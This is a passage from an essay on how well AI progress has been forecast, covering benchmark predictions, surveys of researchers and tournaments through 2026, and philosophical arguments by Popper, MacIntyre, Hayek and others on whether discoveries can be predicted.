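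One reader replied to Steinhardt that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who had collected such cases might still have expected about 13% on MATH, but would have assigned a much higher probability to a jump.

Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of those forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions and gives more weight to forecasters with good records, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was narrow and fairly accurate, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range its forecasters expected.

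Steinhardt's reasoning also held up reasonably well. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how much each would add. Most of them did contribute, plausibly by about as much as he guessed, but he left out the effect of training larger models on more data. Two forecasts are too few to establish skill, but they are good evidence that the first year's error wasn't inherent to forecasting AI progress.

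### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 352 AI researchers answered a survey by Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, about when AI would reach 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked their median dates in June 2023 and found that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six had come later or were overdue. Some dates were exactly right, including 2023 for writing a good high-school history essay and 2019 for playing poker at the level of the World Series. Only one milestone, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals.

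Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers, and this time nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

Nine milestones came early and none came late, but this is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks. A milestone can be late only after its expected date has passed, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so none could have been late by June 2023. The nine were also not independent. AI systems had already reached three of them, including the poker milestone, before the survey began, so those answers reflect ignorance of existing AI systems more than poor foresight. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for another five, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

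Alexander also doubts that the 2016 group had much insight. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical expected date moved three years later, as though researchers partly chose a number of years away that sounded right ("about five years") rather than a date. Five to ten years happened to be a good answer for many tasks in 2016 but a bad one in 2022. The answers also depended heavily on how questions were worded. The 2016 median for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about automating every occupation, which she regarded as the same question.

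Later events have made the 2016 survey look worse on mathematics. The researchers surveyed that year did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 said 2037. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. The 2016 forecast was therefore about 40 years too late, whereas the errors Alexander could count in that survey were all about five years or less.

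Metaculus forecasters have done better than chance on AI, but less well than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often something has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on questions of all kinds and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI, though the AI questions may have been harder. The site's expected date for a modest form of general AI has also changed a lot. It began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose again by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell sharply in April 2022.

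### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI benchmark scores a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. The last column below gives the median forecaster's expected rise as a share of the actual rise. Both rises start from the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, although some people answered using older figures.

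| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

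Four of the five forecasts were too low, though two of those were nearly perfect, and the fifth was too high. This is a much better record than forecasters had in 2022. The respondents weren't typical, however. Most had some experience working on AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Despite their bullish views, they did not overshoot on the whole. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

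The reasons people gave for the Cybench forecast point to two avoidable errors. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm the public.

The respondents were less accurate in predicting how OpenAI would rate its own models' risks. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, marginally worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are very few to judge by.

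### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of several hundred AI experts and 60 superforecasters. In April 2026, the longest software tasks an AI system could complete with 80% success took a skilled person about an hour and a half. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated it at 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

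That model may well have existed when the survey began, in which case the experts were forecasting something Anthropic could already have measured. The same thing had happened with the MMLU question. A person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament told Steinhardt that they had skipped that question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The public's ceiling on such questions is lower than an insider's, as with the company release dates.

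Secrecy doesn't explain the panel's longer forecasts, though. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% measure keeps doubling every four months or so, like the 50% measure discussed earlier, AI would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply.

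The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). In September 2026, before the earliest of those dates, OpenAI published an AI-written, computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

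However, the panel's question depends on the institute that awards the prize, which requires at least two years between publication and recognition. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, had found this rule and put the chance at 2%. That forecast should get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI did the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. Some panellists gave low numbers because of the same rule and others because they believed AI could not do such work, so no single score can show how well the panel foresaw the mathematics.

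The panellists also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Many panellists with high forecasts cited this. One who disagreed cited the president of the prize-giving institute, who said in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Hassabis's date was off by about two months, though a rival company was the first to solve one. Forecasters still can't simply trust company leaders, because leaders make many such statements and people tend to remember the ones that came true.

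In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions that were less technical than her revised forecast of METR's task horizon, discussed earlier. She gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI had clearly done two, completing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems got full marks. Two more, a short visual novel and a publishable mathematics paper, were arguable. Organising a wedding was still far off. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the count is consistent with her probabilities.

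The jump on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive puzzles, was faster than any of these. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI had used a test setup adapted to its own models, and the score on the standard setup was 70.3%. Whether a forecast of at least 90% by the end of November was correct would therefore depend on which setup counted.

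The jump shows that a starting score near zero is a poor guide to how much a system must improve to succeed. As with the 50-step tasks in the previous chapter, a system can fail nearly everything and still need only a modest improvement. MATH scores had already gone from 7% to 50% in under a year, so by March 2026 forecasters had good reason to allow for a jump of this kind. Measuring anyone's forecasting error would require more than the jump itself: probabilities written down between March and November, for a stated setup.

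### Forecasts that keep getting shorter

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts sharply in November 2026. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that its authors all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

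In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median year if they did. The panel used a different definition, which covers nearly all desk work and limits cost, and it answered half a year earlier. But it's hard to see how both groups could be close to right unless the panellists were very slow to agree or AI remained expensive for decades after it could do the work.

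Repeated revisions in one direction are stronger evidence of a forecaster's bias when they occur across many questions than when they concern a single event. In principle, a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today. A forecast of 20% should be the average of next month's possible forecasts, such as an even chance of 10% or 30%. Upward and downward revisions should therefore balance over many questions, but they need not balance for one event. If something has a 10% chance and then happens, the forecast has to climb from 10% to 100%, however well the forecaster reasons. The group's revision to its forecast for a single development is therefore weak evidence of past bias, and no evidence that the new dates are too late or too early.

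### Accuracy over 25 years

Nobody has a long record of precise AI forecasts to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a comparable record for world politics, asking people in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

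The forecasters estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and that particular borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues compared their estimates with a rule that gave every country the true average frequency of such changes. No real forecaster could have used this rule, because it requires knowing in advance how often the changes would happen. The table gives average Brier scores.

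| Years ahead | Nuclear: average-frequency rule | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: average-frequency rule | Borders: experts and non-experts alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this decline occurs because more countries change over a longer period, which makes the outcomes more uncertain and worsens the rule's scores too. Compared with the rule, the nuclear experts cut the error by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. For borders, forecasters cut it by about a third at ten years and by only an eighth at 25. Neither group had quite reached its forecast horizon.

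In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, so they did not succeed just by naming every suspicious country. Specialists on borders did no better than other educated people. One possible reason for the difference is that experts understand the engineering steps needed to build a bomb and can watch for them, while there is no comparable science of secession.

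Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, that forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and that only three countries crossed the nuclear threshold. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The results refute the claim that all forecasting fails beyond a few years, but they are a weak guide to AI benchmarks, where scores can rise from almost zero to nearly perfect in less time than Tetlock's shortest forecast covered.

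### Bias or ceiling?

A forecaster at the ceiling still makes errors, but over enough independent questions those errors should not lean in one direction. If they do, the forecaster can improve by shifting every forecast the other way, so part of the error was learning error. This argument supports optimism about the 2022 tournament, but it requires independent questions, and the tournament's questions may not have been independent.

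How strongly the tournament's four AI outcomes suggest bias depends on how closely they were linked. The calculations here treat each figure in the first table as the chance of at least that much progress. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts', which would be overwhelming evidence of bias. But better language models help with mathematics, exams and reading at once. If the four were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all of them would equal the chance of the least likely. That was 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters, which is still suspicious, and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts, which could easily be bad luck.

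The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, and adding more AI questions to the same tournament would not locate it. Each error can be written as

error = b + s + e,

where b is the forecasters' lasting bias, s is the surprise that all AI questions share in that period, and e is specific to one question. Averaging over many questions makes the e terms cancel, but leaves b + s. To separate bias from a shared surprise, we need more periods.

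Grouped by period, the record leans towards underestimates without being uniform:

- From 2016 to mid-2023, the researchers' errors were fairly balanced, apart from the milestones that were still decades away.
- From 2021 to 2022, forecasts were far too low on two benchmarks, a little low on one and a little high on another.
- From 2022 to 2023, Steinhardt and Metaculus were about right.
- From 2022 to 2025, the tournament's forecasts were far too low.
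- In 2025, benchmark forecasts were slightly low on the whole.
- In 2026, they have been too low again.

Several of these periods overlap, so they amount to perhaps three or four separate tests. That is too few to rule out a run of fast years that nobody could have foreseen.

Comparing forecasters who had access to the same information gives better evidence. Hypermind's forecasters missed the 2023 MMLU score even though they had a month more information than Metaculus and Steinhardt had already said publicly that their figure looked too low. Metaculus did much better, so a hard ceiling on forecasting doesn't explain Hypermind's error. The readers who knew about LAMBADA, or about the two-year prize rule, also relied on information that others could have looked up. At least some of the error was therefore correctable at the time.

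Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would have helped on MATH in 2022 and on Cybench in 2025, but it would have made the forecasts for image robustness and software fixes worse. Widening the ranges would have been safer. Steinhardt observes that most novices make their 95% intervals too narrow, and the tournament's superforecasters at first put their 95% limit for MATH in 2024 at 55%, a score that AI passed within a year. However, wider ranges make a forecast less useful for planning even as they improve its calibration.

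The record is also biased by what people choose to count. Researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that current systems fail, so most scores have far more room to rise than to fall. The best-known misses are benchmarks where AI improved faster than forecast, and few people mention adversarial CIFAR-10, where it improved more slowly. Predictions that expected progress too soon are easy to find in complete lists of forecasts. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry by about 2021 and to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, but as of June 2023 Alexander counted neither as achieved. Older long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, according to the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy.

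Tournaments reduce the problem because the organisers fix the questions in advance, but they don't eliminate it. In the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold. If AI hadn't won by 2025, that question would probably still be open and not among the 38, so its inclusion depended partly on the forecasters being wrong. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this flaw.

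The next large set of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The forecasts will be about eight years old, long enough to test whether people who forecast well over one or two years keep their advantage over longer periods.

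## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

A record of past forecasts can't show whether the surprises in it were avoidable, and some philosophers have tried to settle the question by logic instead. They argue that nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it. AI progress depends on discoveries, such as better training methods, so if they are right, part of AI's future can't be predicted, however good the data.

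### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known version of this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were theories, Marxism above all, that claim to have found laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's outline, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
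2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can support historical predictions.
5. Therefore the search for laws that would foretell history is misconceived.

Few people dispute the opening premise, and it is especially strong for AI because AI development consists largely of people and machines learning how to do new things.

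Popper's reason for the next premise was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If an engineer in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, and in 1982 he published a fuller argument that no scientist or calculating machine can scientifically predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that works out today the result it will reach tomorrow has already reached it today. A faster machine might predict a slower one, but Popper applied the argument to whole societies, which include all their machines.

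Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. Defining future knowledge as what we don't yet know doesn't show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor can truthfully tell a class that nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is logically fair but makes little practical difference for AI, because researchers have made so many unexpected discoveries that more are very likely.

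A more serious problem is that "predicting knowledge" can mean either stating what a discovery will be or saying that somebody will have made it by a certain date. Popper's reasoning rules out only the first, but his conclusion about history requires ruling out both. Mises Wire mentions people who foresaw television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. The experts who gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 didn't need to know the proof either.

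As Naimisha Forest notes, Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. How much this restricts a forecast of AI therefore depends on whether the outcome is determined by what people discover or merely by the fact that they discover something.

### MacIntyre's wheel

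Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. A forecaster in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, explains that MacIntyre used the story to show that "radical conceptual innovation" is a systematic source of unpredictability in human affairs.

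MacIntyre's argument applies only to "radical" discoveries, meaning those that require a wholly new concept. People imagined flying machines long before anyone built one, but he didn't count this against his argument, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas.

It's hard to say in advance which discoveries depend on a radically new concept. If every successful prediction showed that the concept wasn't radically new, nothing could count against MacIntyre's claim. But the wheel example suggests a limit on which questions a forecaster can ask. In 2015, nobody could have run a forecasting tournament on when researchers would publish the transformer behind today's language models, because nobody had thought of it. Organizers could still have asked when a machine would translate as well as a professional. Questions about AI abilities usually name a task and leave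 the method open, so MacIntyre's argument mostly doesn't apply to them, though it does apply to uses and effects of AI that nobody has imagined yet.

MacIntyre also accepted that researchers can explain how often discoveries occur in a given period, even when they could not have predicted any one of them. He acknowledged that he had no proof that future geniuses could never predict what now seems unpredictable, and said only that he could make no sense of the suggestion that they might.

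### Knowing what, when and how fast

The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb but didn't know when it would be built. He conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before chemists found that uranium atoms could split, and in 1939 he helped to warn the American government about atomic weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, points out that even Szilard could not have told the government that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. It argues from this that people can foresee dangerous AI without being able to date it. That is possible, but one correct prediction of a bomb doesn't show how often such predictions come true, and a forecaster who can't name the year can still give a probability for each decade.

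In algorithms, by contrast, the rate of discovery has been easier to predict than the discoveries themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system has fallen about threefold per year. It attributes such gains largely to many small improvements, and less to a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

The size of the improvements affects how predictable the total is. Suppose discoveries arrive independently at a constant average rate, and efficiency triples in a typical year. The forecaster knows the average rate but nothing about individual discoveries.

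| | Many small discoveries | A few breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each discovery | cuts compute by 5% | cuts compute by two-thirds |
| Average number per year | about 21 | 1 |
| Typical error after one year | a factor of 1.3 | a factor of 3 |
| Typical error after ten years | a factor of 2.1 | a factor of 32 |

With small discoveries, luck largely cancels out. With breakthroughs, there is a 37% chance of none at all in a given year.

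Real forecasters, however, don't know the average rate. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has recently been improving sixfold per year. After ten years, sixfold annual growth gives a result about 1,000 times larger than threefold growth, a gap far greater than the error from luck in either column. The rate could also change, especially if AI systems do more of the research. Popper's logic doesn't make estimating this trend any easier or harder.

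### Predicting a more capable mind

If AI systems make the discoveries, a forecaster may have to predict the behaviour of something more intelligent than any person. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, from a website where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas, illustrates the problem with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so they could not predict its moves. But they knew it was designed to win and probably would. As a chess program gets stronger, its opponent becomes more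 confident that it will win, even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

A chess player can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves, even though the moves determine the result. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, the player writes down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast for the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the player overlooked, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

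The standard chess rating system predicts results without predicting any moves. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The ratings come entirely from past results, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could make the forecast.

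The formula also shows when greater ability doesn't help the forecaster. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, whether they are beginners or the best programs in the world. If several AI companies improve at the same pace, their growing abilities won't make it easier to predict the winner.

The forecaster also has to know what the more capable mind is trying to do. Kasparov knew that Deep Blue was trying to checkmate him, but developers can't be as sure of the aims of a general AI system. Arbital suggests that we could still make some predictions. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it was built to carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for, though this guess is much vaguer than predicting that Deep Blue would win.

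How much a forecaster can rule out also depends on the setting. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but can be confident that it won't knock the board over. A system that can write software, send messages and spend money has many more options, and a forecaster can safely rule out fewer of them.

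Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, presented the argument about moves as a proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that the superintelligence is smarter. The proof works only for a person without help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes this condition, saying that the programmers lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". A beginner with a copy of a chess program may be able to predict its every move by running the copy. Yampolskiy also limited his conclusion to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and he accepted that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

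### What computation rules out

Computer science offers results that sound even more final. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there were a program H that always gave the right answer.
2. A programmer could use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text.
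3. D then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. Whatever answer H gives about D is wrong, so H can't exist.

Turing's theorem applies when a single method must be right about every program, with no limit on time or memory. Forecasting questions have deadlines, and a deadline removes the difficulty in principle. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit.

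The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting totals. A researcher could pick 1,000 programs at random from a large collection, run each for an hour, and estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of the whole collection stops within an hour. Without the time limit, even totals can't always be calculated precisely. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined the probability that a randomly generated program eventually stops, and showed that no program can calculate it to every desired precision.

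MacIntyre thought that a related theorem made the future of mathematics unpredictable. Alonzo Church had proved that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough to express arithmetic, whether it is provable. MacIntyre concluded that no computer program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians would prove within ten years. But he required the program to identify only some of those statements, and Church's theorem rules out only a method that decides every statement in the system. A program can find every statement with a sufficiently short proof by searching all the short proofs. Finding a proof this way would mean making the discovery early, so Popper's point about content still holds. A forecaster who only wants a probability can estimate it from how quickly similar problems have been solved.

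In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to learn what they will do than to carry out every step. His best-known example, rule 30, starts with one black cell in a row of white ones. A fixed rule sets the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The column below the starting cell looks random, and Wolfram believes that the only way to find its millionth colour is to apply the rule row by row.

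Wolfram supported this idea mainly with computer experiments, and it concerns exact results. About half of the cells are black in the part of the column that people have calculated, so someone who can't predict a particular cell can still predict that the next thousand will include about 500 black ones, usually give or take 30. This is the same coarse-graining used in climate forecasts. It doesn't work for every quantity, since some totals may be as hard to calculate as the details, but irreducible details alone don't make a total unpredictable.

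If AI research is irreducible, running an experiment may be the only way to learn its exact result. Even then, Wolfram's claim doesn't determine how accurately an outsider could predict next year's best test score.

### Hayek's patterns

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that we can predict general patterns even when we can't predict the details. He compared an economy to a ball game between players of about equal skill. If we knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, we could probably predict the result. We can't know these things, so we can't predict the result scientifically. But someone who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek called this a pattern prediction and stressed that it can turn out to be false, so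 it has real content.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the wheel or the chess program that nothing about the future can be known. Pennington (2020), in *Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response*, gives an example from markets. If a good becomes scarce, economists can expect its price to rise and buyers to look for substitutes, but they can't say exactly what each buyer will do or how the effects will balance. Similarly, we could predict that if AI makes a service much cheaper, people will buy more of it and the workers who provide it will change what they do, but not how many of them will lose their jobs.

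Hayek probably would not have supported people who forecast unemployment rates. He accepted that scientists can use averages and probabilities for a gas, where it doesn't matter how the individual molecules are connected. He believed these methods fail for an economy, where the result depends on who is connected to whom and on facts scattered among millions of people. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, argues that Hayek's approach implies a problem with theory as well as a shortage of data. Pennington goes further, arguing that because people invent new responses, economists may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone give each one a probability.

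Hayek was right that missing facts can prevent a precise prediction, but a forecast can be useful without being precise. A bookmaker who knows nothing about the state of the players' hearts can still offer well-calibrated odds from their past results. Solar panel costs depend on many connected firms and on inventions nobody foresaw, yet extrapolating their trend predicted them better than assuming no change. Pennington's objection is harder to answer for effects that depend on a new use of AI, because past results may not include anything like that use.

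### A test with real discoveries

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models predict discoveries. Its collection, CUSP, has 17,429 questions of four kinds, based on 4,760 advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science advances came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from lists of popular papers and from benchmark records. The table shows how six models did on advances made after their training data ended.

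| Task | Scores of the six models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a stated result will appear by a given date | 45–53% | 50% by chance |
| Choose the method that will work from four options | 43–79% | 25% by chance |
| Propose a method | 3.3–5.0 out of 10 | none |
| Give the month of the advance (1 is exactly right) | 0.18–0.50 | 0.58–0.86 for always giving the average date |

Wu and colleagues write that the models scored 43.5–52.6% on the yes-or-no questions, although the lowest score in their results table is 45.3%. Either way, every model scored below the 57% they report for always answering no.

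These results seem to reverse the philosophers' claim, because the models were good at choosing how a discovery would happen but poor at predicting whether it would. But the multiple-choice questions listed the right idea among the options, so the models didn't have to think of it. When they had to come up with a method themselves, even the best model, GPT-5.4, scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched what the scientists had done. Its proposals were often feasible but differed from the ones that led to the discovery. These results are consistent with MacIntyre's argument, since anyone who can describe the wheel, even as one of four options, has already invented it.

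The yes-or-no questions tested whether a model could tell the details of a published result from a plausible alternative, so they weren't really about whether an advance would occur either. Hayek thought we should not expect to predict such details. The questions whose correct answer was no came from altering real findings. One real finding was that, in mice, certain drugs strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening some of their side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no to this finding and yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief.

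For the same reason, the 57% reflects the mix of questions that Wu and colleagues wrote and doesn't measure how often research succeeds. It also doesn't seem comparable with the models' scores, which combine each claim with its negation to correct for a tendency to favor yes or no. Under that system, always answering no would earn 50%.

GPT-5.4 scored 49% on yes-or-no questions about advances made after its training data ended and about 50% on questions about earlier advances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53% on the later advances and about 50% on the earlier ones. If the models had scored poorly because the future is unpredictable, they should have done much better on results that were already public when developers trained them. The questions must have been hard for some other reason, such as their detail.

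Wu and colleagues also tested people and an older model, GPT-4o, on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background evidence. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40% for GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-4o's accuracy was well below the highest possible with that evidence. However, the people answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but they may still have known how the field had developed since.

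The models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. Some of this error may come from the choice of questions. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A sensible guess is five years, which would be right on average. But in a test that includes only advances from the first two years, that guess would be four years too late on average. CUSP has the same bias because it can't include discoveries that scientists have not yet made. The rule of always giving the average date has an even greater advantage, because it uses an average that nobody could have known beforehand.

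Questions written before the outcome avoid part of this problem, and Wu and colleagues have begun to collect some. In April 2026, the record on a version of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, was 79.6%. They asked the models when the record would reach 83%, without specifying what discovery would make that possible. All the models predicted that it would happen, but Claude Opus 4.8 got there sooner than they predicted, scoring 83.4% in May.

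## Can a forecast be accurate if people react to it?

AI models' forecasts of when the OSWorld record would reach 83% almost certainly had no effect on the date, but other forecasts about AI can change the events they describe. If people believe that AI will soon cause a wave of cyberattacks, they may improve their security so that fewer attacks succeed. Researchers call a forecast performative when publishing it changes the chance of the event. Some social scientists have concluded that nobody can reliably predict what people will do if those people hear the prediction, which would mean that better data could not make such forecasts reliable.

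### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any widely accepted economic forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019), a blog post, reproduces the passage from Walter Friedman's history of economic forecasters. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to the end of the line, Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can anticipate that, Holmes can anticipate Moriarty's response, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was worse in a real economy because more people are involved.

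Morgenstern later helped found game theory, which has an answer to the puzzle. If the two stations are equally good for both men, Holmes should toss a coin. Moriarty's best forecast is then 50% for each station, which is well calibrated but doesn't help him catch Holmes. A rival who benefits from being unpredictable can therefore impose a real ceiling, even on a forecaster who understands the situation perfectly.

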